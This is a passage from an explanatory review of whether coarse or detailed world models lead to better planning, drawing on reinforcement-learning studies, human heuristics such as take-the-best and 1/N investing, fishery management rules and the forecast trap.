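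Jiang's team tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65. That corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100. Random problems like these probably exaggerate the benefit of a short horizon. Each action leads to one of five states chosen at random, so its effects fade quickly, unlike those of a fall down a staircase, and a short-sighted planner misses little.

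The agent therefore has to use its data to find the best horizon. Jiang's team had some success with cross-validation, in which the agent plans with a model fitted to part of its data and scores the plan in a model fitted to the rest. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data they tried. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a planner that adjusts its horizon from state to state, looking further ahead where the model has proved reliable.

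Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the horizon is one of several ways to restrict a planner. They prove that for any restricted set of policies, the loss is at most the gap between the best policy overall and the best one in the set, plus twice the largest error in the predicted value of any policy in the set. A smaller set may exclude good policies, but it also leaves fewer for the model to overrate. Their experiments varied three things:

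- **Discounting.** They repeated the test on random problems and got the same U-shaped curve, with the smallest loss at an intermediate discount factor that rose with the amount of data.
- **Exploration.** The planner assumed that it would act at random some fraction of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's errors. An intermediate fraction worked best, and the best fraction fell as data increased. The curves were almost a mirror image of those for discounting, perhaps because random actions make the distant future count for less.
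- **Policy size.** In a simulated Moon landing, they trained policies inside a learned model and varied the number of units in the policy's neural network from 1 to 2,000. Larger policies scored higher and higher in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real task.

The experiments support the theory's general pattern but not its numbers. When Arumugam and colleagues calculated Jiang's bound for the random problems, an intermediate horizon gave the lowest bound only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples. Below that range, the bound was lowest for a planner that counts only the immediate reward. In the experiments, an intermediate horizon performed best with at most 500 recorded steps.

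The landing experiment is also weak evidence about scarce data, because its model learned from 8 million steps (40,000 episodes of 200 steps each). The model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, so its errors may have occurred because it was too small to fit the data well, or because some situations were missing from the recordings. Restricting the policy helped anyway, which suggests that it works for several kinds of error. None of these experiments made the world model coarser.

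### Does the argument survive very large models?

In the classical account, a model's error on new data falls as engineers add parameters, then rises once the model starts fitting noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a neural network's error may fall again if engineers keep adding parameters after the network already fits its training data perfectly. Researchers call this double descent and generally attribute it to the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit.

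*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that engineers can keep a model flexible and build in a soft preference for simple ones, rather than restrict it to a small class of solutions. In the door example, a third model can do this by using the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler applied to the optimiser's curse. Like the detailed model, it has ten parameters, but because these doors differ so little, it estimates that a door with a perfect record opens about 71% of the time. The robot therefore takes the eleventh door when there is one and otherwise picks the door with the best record, which avoids the mistakes of the other two models.

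The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a world model will overfit, although making a model larger can still hurt its predictions. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models with 6 million to 300 million parameters on 26 Atari games, using about two hours of play per game. Larger models predicted unseen recordings better in 12 games and worse in six. In another six, size made little difference beyond the smallest models. In the last two, predictions got worse and then better as model size increased.

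These differences carried over to behaviour. In the game Amidar, a policy trained inside a 12-layer model played better than one trained inside a 48-layer model, while in Demon Attack a 48-layer model beat a 24-layer one. Even the 12-layer model has nearly 40 million parameters, so it is coarse only by comparison. The harm disappeared when Kim trained a single model on all 26 games together, and larger versions, up to about 1.2 billion parameters, did at least as well as smaller ones on every game. At a given size, though, models that specialised in one game still predicted it better in the games Kim compared.

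With much more data, large learned simulators have achieved things that no small model has. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, then practised entirely inside the model. It was the first agent to obtain a diamond in the real game from recordings alone, and it did so in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards the diamond, in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for an agent built on a large vision-language model.

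So for common events in a well-recorded environment, scarce data are no longer a strong reason to choose a coarse model. But even a very large dataset can contain little about a particular situation. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model of the same type on hundreds of hours of video from 200 simulated tasks, and found that its convincing but false predictions clustered in situations that the data covered thinly. The 20 best-covered tasks supplied 26% of the video frames, while the 20 worst-covered supplied 0.7%.

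Hansen and Wang conclude that the problem comes mainly from poor data coverage, which more parameters alone won't fix. They reduced the problem by drawing training examples equally from each task. They also adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 recorded runs, chosen to include what it predicted worst.

### Rare events and old data

Fifty more recordings are easy to get in a simulator, but engineers would want to avoid recording 50 real falls down a staircase. In the delivery example, the route along the edge is worth taking only if the robot falls on fewer than about one trip in 590. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would need about 1,770 trips along the edge without a fall. Trips down the middle of the corridor don't count towards this total, however many there are. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the robot would complete 1,770 trips without falling only about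 17% of the time, so engineers would usually need more trips.

To estimate a separate rate for each of ten floor surfaces, the engineers would need ten times as many trips. A model can therefore have abundant data about ordinary driving but too little about falls, like the robot with four tries per door. Pooling the surfaces gives a steadier estimate but would hide a surface that is much more dangerous than the rest.

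The bounds above also assume that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act. As n grows, the estimation error shrinks to zero only for the environment that produced the data. Suppose the robot has tried each of the ten doors thousands of times, and then someone replaces all the locks. The new opening rates have the same average and spread as the old ones but are otherwise unrelated. The detailed model now has a typical error of about 0.07, compared with about 0.05 for the coarse one, and collecting more data from the old locks would not make the detailed model more accurate than the coarse one.

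Coarseness helps here because the change affected only details the coarse model ignores. If a power fault had instead lowered every door's rate by 20 percentage points, both models would be wrong by about 0.2.

Large models have the same limit. When Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from only the main part of Minecraft, it made poor predictions for the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks. They also trained a model with added video from the Nether and another unfamiliar region, but no record of the players' actions there. By one measure of image accuracy, it predicted the effects of actions in both regions about three-quarters as well as a model trained with all the actions.

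Size also does not prevent the shift in visited states that an agent causes when its policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

In fisheries, a changing environment may favour the more detailed model. Simple fishery models usually assume that the sea will keep behaving as it did when the records were made. Holden and colleagues point out that climate change undermines this assumption, and that a more complex model can include the climate as an input.

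## What does research on human heuristics and simple decision rules show?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether ignoring information makes people's decisions better or worse. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people rarely look for the best option, because finding it is often beyond any mind or computer. Instead they "satisfice", meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. A house-hunter might set a price and a number of bedrooms, then buy the first house that fits. Satisficing is part of what Simon called bounded rationality, which is deciding sensibly with limited time, knowledge and computing power.

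In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that heuristics, or shortcuts that ignore some information, can make judgements more accurate, even when information and computation are free. They say there is usually a point beyond which more information does harm, though they don't claim that less is always better. Many researchers had assumed that heuristics give up some accuracy to save effort.

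Most of these heuristics are simple rules, not simple world models. A baseball player can catch a high ball by watching it and running at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant. The player ends up where the ball comes down without predicting its flight. This rule is a policy that works through feedback. A player with a simple world model would instead predict the landing point, ignoring wind and spin, for example, and then run there. The success of a simple rule therefore supports coarse world models only if the reason it works also applies to them.

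### Take-the-best

The best-known of these rules, take-the-best, uses yes-or-no facts, called cues, to judge which of two options scores higher on some measure. A cue's validity is how often it has been right in past comparisons where it favoured one option. The rule checks the cues from most to least valid and chooses the option favoured by the first cue that separates the two.

Suppose someone has to say which of two cities, A or B, is larger, and knows four things about each (the validities here are invented). The most valid cue, at 90%, is whether the city hosts trade fairs. Both do, so the rule uses the next cue, whether the city has a top-league football team (85%). Only A has one, so the answer is A. The rule never uses the last two cues, a mainline station (75%) and a university (70%), although only B has them.

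A rule called tallying, which counts the cues on each side, would choose B by two to one. Weighing the cues properly is harder because their evidence may overlap. The football team favours A by 17 to 3. If the station and the university are independent evidence, together they favour B by 7 to 1, so B is slightly more likely to be larger. But if the university adds nothing once we know about the station, they favour B by only 3 to 1, and A is the better answer. A method that properly weighs all four cues has to estimate this overlap from data, while take-the-best ignores it.

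In 2000, Todd and Gigerenzer reported how four methods performed on 20 datasets, ranging from city sizes to house prices. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, estimates a weight for each cue and adds up the weighted cues. The "minimalist" rule works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
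|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit it, but take-the-best beat it by three percentage points on new cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that experienced decision theorists, when asked to guess the result, usually said take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse.

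Regression was sometimes a weak benchmark, though. One of the 20 tests was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, points out that the regression had 18 variables and was fitted to only half of 57 schools, so nobody should have expected it to do well.

In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger competitors, including a neural network and a program that learns decision trees. On the city-size task, take-the-best matched or beat them when training used up to 40% of the cities, but did worse than them when it used more. Brighton then noticed that the test had included the training cities, which favours methods that fit those cities closely. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size.

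That isn't true of every task. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed a dataset of 22 houses with ten cues to their prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100. In the ten doors example, the coarse model's advantage also disappeared as the robot collected more data.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also tested their explanation by modifying take-the-best to account for overlap between cues. The modified rule recalculates each cue's validity after taking the earlier cues into account. On the city task, this lowered its accuracy to that of the more complex methods. They traced such differences mainly to variance. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, the modified rule did better than the original, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Whether ignoring overlap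 improves accuracy therefore depends on the environment.

### Dividing money equally

Investors face a similar problem when dividing money among assets. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory shows how to get the best balance of return and risk, given each asset's expected return and how the assets move together. For 50 assets, an investor must estimate 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. A simpler rule, 1/N, puts the same amount into each asset and requires no estimates.

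DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with 1/N, the rule of splitting money equally among N assets, on seven datasets. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on new data in return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio, or the amount of trading required. The gain from optimising was smaller than the loss from estimation error. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals*, cites an estimate that Markowitz's optimising method would need 500 years of data to do better than 1/N, the rule Markowitz used for his own money.

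Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the study, and their title sums up the result: *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. Other researchers say their optimising rules beat equal weighting (1/N). Li compares 13 of these rules with 1/N across many datasets, because a win on a few may depend on which datasets the researchers chose.

The 1/N rule is also the best plan under a very coarse model, in which every asset has the same expected return and risk and every pair is equally correlated. This is like using one opening rate for all ten doors. The rule's success is therefore some evidence about simple models in this case. But it also depends on no single mistake being very harmful, since an investor who spreads money over 50 shares can't lose much by misjudging one of them. A robot takes one route at a time, so if it treated all its routes as equally good, it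 would sometimes take a dangerous one along the stairs.

### Simple rules for catching fish

The fishery studies in the previous section compared simple and detailed models of fish stocks. Geromont and Butterworth (2015), in *Complex assessments or simple management procedures for efficient fisheries management*, instead compared detailed models with simple rules for setting catch limits. They looked back over 20 years at four North Atlantic stocks whose managers had relied on complex assessments based on the ages of the fish, and simulated what would have happened if a simple rule had set the limits. The rules produced nearly the same catches at nearly the same risk, and their limits changed much less from year to year.

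*Effective Fisheries Management with Few Data* (Geromont, 2014) describes rules that set catch limits without predicting how a fish stock will change. It applies them to sole and plaice in the North Sea, and to witch flounder and American plaice off New England. One rule raises or lowers the limit according to the recent trend in a yearly survey of the stock. Another compares the average of the last four surveys with a target. A third, included as a benchmark, sets the same limit every year.

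Geromont tuned each rule on 1,000 simulated futures, so that in only about 2.5% of them would the spawning stock end up smaller than it really was 20 years later. For North Sea sole, the tuned rules would then have done this under the conditions that actually occurred:

| | Average catch per year (tonnes) | Average yearly change in catch | Final spawning stock (actual = 1) | Lowest spawning stock |
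|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 22,364 | 15% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Trend rule | 20,722 | 11% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Target rule | 20,553 | 7% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Constant catch | 16,265 | 1% | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The two rules that respond to the survey reduced the catch by 7% or 8% and left almost twice as many spawning fish. The constant limit reduced the catch by 27%, because a limit that doesn't respond to feedback must always be low enough for bad years. When Geromont tuned the constant limit with hindsight instead, it allowed 22,465 tonnes a year and the stock ended at its real final level. In the simulated futures, the same limit typically left the stock at about 40% of that level, and sometimes wiped it out.

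The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assessments. Managers of North Sea sole deliberately allowed heavy fishing to protect jobs, so bad predictions weren't the only cause of the low stock. The simulation also assumed that boats catch exactly what the limit allows.

Geromont chose and tuned the simple rules inside a detailed, age-structured simulation. The thesis also recommends a full assessment every few years to check that the stock is still behaving as expected. The study therefore supports running a simple rule with feedback, but it used a detailed world model to find that rule.

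The rules also have limits. In separate simulations, Geromont tested a rule that uses only the average length of the fish caught. It still worked with misreported catches and noisier data, but it did much worse when the stock had already fallen to 5% of its unfished size, or when the fish were much less productive than those the rule was designed for.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues agree that heuristics sometimes outperform more complex models, but they reject the usual explanation. They prove that a Bayesian model turns into tallying or take-the-best when its prior (the assumptions built in before any data) is infinitely strong. If that is right, the heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions suit the environment, and a model with a weaker prior should do better still.

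Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y holds the outcomes of past comparisons and X holds the cues. The first term is the error on those comparisons and the second is a penalty on large weights. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, a larger θ means a stronger prior expectation that the weights are near zero.

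Tallying follows from adding the assumption that we know which way each cue points. The prior for each weight is then half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with a width of η. As η shrinks, the data have less influence and the average value of every weight approaches η√(2/π), so the weights become tiny but equal. A comparison depends only on which side has the higher total, so tiny equal weights give the same answers as counting cues.

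Take-the-best needs a different prior, which suppresses what the model learns about the overlap between cues. When this prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. If the model then follows only its strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best. With no prior, the model makes the same choices as regression.

Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of models on the 20 datasets on which the heuristics had become known for performing well. For tallying, they used 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. A prior of intermediate strength did best in every dataset at every sample size. The second family of models, which includes take-the-best, also performed best with a prior of intermediate strength in all 20 datasets.

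Ordinary regression beat tallying in the first test, contrary to the earlier results. Parpart and colleagues explain that the test gave both methods the direction of each cue, so regression couldn't get the directions wrong. When the methods had to learn the directions, the heuristics again beat regression.

These results refute the strong claim that throwing information away can be better than making the best use of it. Giving less weight to information that the data barely support helps, but ignoring it completely usually goes too far. The Bayesian model of the ten doors works this way, and it made better choices than the other two models.

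The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a heuristic can beat a particular complex method when that method has little data and no suitable prior. The heuristic also needs fewer cues (take-the-best looked at about a third of them). The guarantee that more information never hurts also assumes a correctly specified Bayesian model. In the tests, the researchers could see which prior strength did best on the new cases, whereas an agent has to choose one before it meets them.

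This matters most when conditions change. These experiments didn't test that, because the training and test cases came from the same datasets. After thousands of tries on the ten doors, the Bayesian model barely pulls its estimates towards the average. If someone then replaces the locks, it will do about as badly as the detailed model and worse than the single rate. To avoid this, its prior would have to include the possibility of new locks.

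### Simplifying to suit the task

People also plan with simplified world models, and this research bears more directly on how an AI agent should plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to move a dot through mazes. Each maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the middle and several other obstacles that changed from maze to maze. According to their theory, people choose a few obstacles and plan as if the others weren't there.

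They define the value of a simplified picture c as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

π_c is the plan that looks best in the simplified picture, and |c| is the number of obstacles in it. U is how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step costs 1. An obstacle is therefore worth including only if ignoring it would cost more than one step. Because U refers to the real maze, a simplification gets no credit for a plan that merely looks good. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who pulls a coffee table across a living room without thinking about the couch, and then stumbles over it.

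In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings followed the theory's predictions. Later mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but still important for choosing it, and the theory also predicted how well people remembered those. The theory still improved predictions after Ho and colleagues accounted for the memories of people who had only looked at the mazes or followed a route, so looking and following didn't fully explain the results. In another version, people had to move a mouse over obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to reveal the ones the theory predicted.

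A fixed coarse model leaves out the same details whatever the task. A robot whose map omits furniture plans every trip without it, whereas a person can ignore the couch when walking to the window and include it when moving the table.

Ho and colleagues left open how people find a good simplification. Finding the best one by their definition means planning with every subset of obstacles (128 subsets for seven obstacles) and testing each plan in the full maze, which is far more work than planning once with every obstacle included. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people build the simplification while they plan. In their account, people imagine moving towards the goal, look at the real scene just ahead of the imagined position, and add any obstacle in the way. They may later forget obstacles that no longer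 matter.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho's nine experiments and highlighted three. In the two that used a mouse, their model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier theory. In the memory experiment, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.95 for their model and 0.93 for the earlier theory. In simulated mazes, their model also represented fewer obstacles on average, without producing worse plans.

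The method works because the whole maze stays in view and obstacles matter only when the dot is close to them. A planner with only a coarse model can't look up what the model left out or notice a danger that its sensors can't yet detect.

People's simplifications are also imperfect. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that attention spills over from relevant obstacles in a maze to irrelevant ones nearby. People came closer to the ideal simplification when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. Spillover affected some people much more than others.

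Including extra obstacles in a mental model mostly wastes effort, but leaving some out can be dangerous. A driver who thinks only about the car being overtaken may hit another one in the passing lane. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies Ho's theory to driving and tries to infer from drivers' behaviour what they tend to overlook, such as ice.

People also leave out chance when they plan. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) gave people planning tasks with varying amounts of randomness. The more random the task, the less effort people put into planning, and they chose as if the result of each action were certain. They still planned, but with a simpler world model. If the delivery robot planned this way, it would expect to go straight every time it drove forward, so it would take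 the shorter route along the edge of the stairs.

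## Can a model that predicts better lead to worse decisions?

Yes, it can. Engineers usually fit a world model to predict everything in its data as well as possible on average, but a decision may depend on only a few of those predictions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch. Training improves the model's next-step predictions in the hope that the agent's reward will improve too.

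In an invented example, the delivery robot can reach an office through the kitchen or the lobby. Its model predicts travel times for those two routes and eight others in the building.

| | True time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the kitchen | 60 s | 63 s | 70 s |
| Through the lobby | 64 s | 61 s | 74 s |
| Error on each of the other eight routes | – | 1 s | 10 s |
| Average error over all ten routes | – | 1.4 s | 10 s |

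Model A is about seven times more accurate on average, but it sends the robot through the lobby, which takes four seconds longer than the kitchen. Model B overestimates the time for every route by ten seconds, so it still ranks the kitchen first. The delay hardly matters here, but the same kind of mistake led to falls in the staircase example.

Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for small changes to a trained model that would lower its reward without making its predictions worse. The model had earned a reward of 176 at balancing a pole on a moving cart. Changing only the last layer of the neural network, about 1% of its parameters, cut the reward to 98, while the model's prediction score on recorded data rose slightly. Because the researchers chose the changes to lower the reward, the result shows that a model with a good prediction score can lead to bad decisions, but not how often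 that happens. In ordinary training on the same task, though, the reward peaked and then declined while the error on held-out data was still slowly falling.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests whether the location of the errors causes the difference by moving errors from one part of a model to another while keeping the total about the same. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and six don't, such as the position of a wandering object.

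They started from the true rules and added random noise to the predictions. A model with noise only on the irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, the same as a perfect model. Another model, with most of its effective noise on the relevant numbers, succeeded 37% of the time, although the two models' total errors differed by only about 1%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. (At −1, the model with less error would always be the better planner.)

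When the researchers trained neural networks to predict the grid world, leaving out the irrelevant variables cut success from 75% to 4%, even though the preceding point seems to favor leaving them out. They attribute the failure to imagined paths that drifted away from the training data. Of the seven networks they trained, the one that failed had the lowest error on the relevant variables.

Rare events also caused problems. A network trained on random movements seldom saw the agent pick up the key, so it never learned that the agent would then have it. The network's average errors were small, but the agent never reached the goal. Giving extra weight to key pickups and door openings produced the highest success rate, 79%, though the difference between that and 75% is within the margin of error. An attempt to estimate from data which variables matter also failed. A designer who wants to keep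 only what a decision needs therefore has to find out what that is, and average prediction error is little help in doing so.

### The forecast trap

In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) found a similar problem in simulated fisheries. In the first example, striped bass and cormorants feed on three competing species of river herring. A manager must balance conserving cormorants (half the score) against catching bass and herring (a quarter each). The manager can count bass and cormorants but not herring, and must fix the amount of fishing at the start.

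The manager can choose between two models, both of which treat the three herring species as one. Model A keeps the feeding links between the species. Model B leaves out the link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between cormorants and herring. Both are consistent with the limited historical records.

Model A accurately forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants far into the future, but under its plan both populations declined, and the manager achieved only 38% of the attainable score. Model B predicted too many bass and too few cormorants, and the real numbers fell well outside its predicted range. Its plan still achieved almost the highest possible score.

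Model A's forecasts were accurate for the plan the manager carried out. But model A must have ranked model B's plan too low, or the manager would have chosen it. A manager who follows model A never tries model B's plan and so never sees the mistake.

Of Boettiger's two examples, only this one compares a structurally simpler model with a richer one. It shows that the simpler model can lead to a better plan, but one pair of models can't show that simplifying usually helps. Model B's omissions happened to do little harm to the plan, and other omissions might have ruined it.

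The second example shows more clearly how a model that predicts badly can lead to good decisions. In it, a manager sets a yearly catch limit for one species of fish. Models 1 and 2 are the same equation with different parameters, so neither is simpler. An earlier version of the study, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the formulas. If Y is the stock left after fishing, both models predict that it will grow by rY(1 − Y/K) in a year. Model 1 has r = 2 and K = 16, and model 2 has r = 0.5 and K = 10. The true growth is 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10).

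Leaving aside chance and discounting, the best policy is to hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the growth each year. The formulas then give:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock size with the fastest growth | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Predicted growth at that size | 8.00 | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| True growth at that size | 1.64 | 0.63 | 1.64 |

Model 1 overestimates growth almost fivefold, but it correctly identifies the stock size at which growth is fastest, and the policy depends only on that size. Model 2 is much more accurate overall, but its policy keeps the stock too small, so the fishery yields less than half of what it could.

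Boettiger then let the manager, who started out 99% sure of model 1, update that belief each year by comparing the models' forecasts with what happened. After one year the manager was almost certain that model 2 was right. Later years seemed to confirm this, because the stock stayed within the range that model 2 predicted and the poor catches looked like the best the fishery could do. The manager made the same mistake when given 42 versions of the equation instead of two, though the results were slightly better.

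Boettiger reports the outcome as −58% with two models and −32% with 42. These figures make sense as losses from learning, meaning that the manager earned about 58% less with two models, and 32% less with 42, than by continuing to trust model 1. The wording suggests that they are earnings as a share of what model 1 alone would have earned, but earnings can't be negative here because they count only the value of the fish caught. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because in the 2021 version the manager with two models earned 31% of model 1's value, a loss of 69%.

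The problem was that neither model was true, and the one with the better forecasts led to the worse policy. Overfitting was not the cause. Boettiger scored the forecasts only on observations made afterwards, using a scoring rule under which no forecast can do better on average than the true probabilities. More years under the same policy would only have made the manager surer of model 2.

A manager could escape the trap by trying something that looks like a mistake under the trusted model. If the manager cut the catch and let the stock grow to 8, model 2 would predict growth of 0.8 a year, but actual growth would be about twice that. The mismatch would show that the manager needs other models, though it wouldn't vindicate model 1, which predicts growth of 8. Boettiger also recommends looking for policies that work acceptably across many models. The simulations can't show how common the trap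 is in real fisheries.

### Choosing a model by its results

Another response is to judge each model by how well its plan works. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) did this for misspecified models in *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*. Their method starts from the parameters that fit the data best. It changes one parameter slightly, works out the best plan under the changed model, and estimates the reward that plan would really earn. If the estimate goes up, it keeps the change. It then repeats the search from random starting parameters.

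The method makes these estimates without running every plan on the real system. It takes the plan's first action and searches the recordings for a step with the same action and the most similar starting state. It then moves to the state that followed in the recording and repeats the search with the plan's next action, until it has pieced together a whole trip. The estimate is the average reward over several such trips. It doesn't use the candidate model's own predictions, so a plan can't score well just because its model predicted a good outcome.

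Joseph and colleagues' method looks for the model whose plan works best, even if another model predicts better. They prove that it finds this model when given unlimited data and computing power. They tested it on two standard simulated tasks and on a physical one, which was to keep a pivoting plate pointed into a current of water. Nobody can write down the exact physics of that system. The method often did better than choosing the model with the best fit.

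The estimates are unreliable, though, for situations the recordings don't cover. If every recording of the delivery robot comes from the middle of the corridor, the nearest match for a step along the edge of the stairs is a step in the middle. The pieced-together trip would contain no falls, so the edge route would look safe. Picking the model with the highest estimate also brings back the optimiser's curse.

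Engineers can adjust a model for both prediction and planning. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* describes a method that does this during use, by fitting the model to recent observations and making the goal look easier to reach. When appearance or physics changed, the method raised planning success by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for adjusting the model for prediction alone. In one navigation task with distorted images, however, both kinds of adjustment made planning worse.

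### What a model has to preserve

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a planner needs from its model. Many planners repeatedly calculate

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here v assigns each state a number, such as the reward the agent can expect from there on. The right-hand side is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take under policy π and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v if both give the same result in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

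Suppose the robot drives through a doorway and is equally likely to end up on the left tile, worth 4, or the right tile, worth 6. A simpler model predicts that it always lands on the centre tile, worth 5. That prediction is wrong every time, but the average value is 5 either way, so the planner loses nothing by using the model. The usual method of fitting models might still reject it, because it assigns zero probability to both of the real outcomes. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model in a class may fail to be value equivalent even when the class contains one that is.

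"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, which doesn't predict what the board will look like. The principle also justifies some coarse models, since a designer can choose the simplest of several equivalent models without losing any reward.

The guarantee covers only the chosen policies and functions. If a spill makes the left tile worth −10, the true average drops to −2, but the simpler model still gives 5, so the robot goes through. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the designer adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left when all possible policies and functions are included.

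### Realistic video and useful plans

Many newer world models generate video, and people often judge them by how realistic the video looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that realism helps an agent act. Each time the agent replans, the world model generates views of what the agent would see if it followed each candidate plan.

In one task, an agent had to identify a partly hidden object by moving around to see it better. It succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. With SVD, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it succeeded 57.7% of the time using the model as released and 61.0% after SVD was trained further on views paired with the actions that led to them. With the same kind of training for Wan2.1, the agent reached 62.6%, so it still did better with the larger model when both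 had suitable data.

High visual quality didn't guarantee success in these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that controllability, meaning how well the generated views follow the agent's intended actions, mattered more. They measured controllability by comparing the predicted images with the real ones, so it is a kind of prediction accuracy. Their result is evidence against judging models by visual quality, but it doesn't show that accurate predictions are unimportant.

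World models helped much less when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best one raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 trials. The researchers think this is because contact and precise movement are harder to predict than a change of view. The agent probably needs a more accurate model of the physics for these tasks. *WorldArena* (2026) likewise found that the commercial video models with the best visual scores did only slightly better on measures specific to robots.

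In other recent work, the poor decisions may come from the planner. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a simulated task of moving between two rooms. For nearby goals, the versions with better one-step predictions planned better. For distant goals, the least accurate version succeeded 54% of the time, while the other two succeeded 12% and 20% of the time, both less often than an agent that moved at random. The versions also differed in how much of the past they could use, which might explain the result.

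A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), argues that the model already contained the information the planner needed, but the planner scored plans in a way that couldn't use it. If so, prediction wasn't the problem, and replacing the model with a simpler one would be the wrong fix. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests for this kind of problem by replacing the planner's learned model with a perfect simulator, so any remaining failures can't come from prediction errors.

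### The case for a more general model

Inaccuracy is not an advantage in itself. The true model would have given the fishery manager the best forecasts and the best policy. The simulation lemma shows that a model whose errors are small enough everywhere also produces a nearly optimal plan. Objective mismatch arises when two models are both noticeably wrong and the more accurate one has its errors where they harm decisions more. Boettiger notes that a more flexible statistical model could escape the trap in the one-species example, given enough data from a wide enough range of stock sizes.

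An accurate general model is also useful when the task changes. In a second task on the grid, Wang, Fan and Huang used a colour, one of the previously irrelevant numbers, to determine which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 97% of the time in the original task but 82% in the new one, where it sometimes led the agent into the hazard. A model with similar noise on a number that remained irrelevant still succeeded 97% of the time, although its total error was slightly higher.

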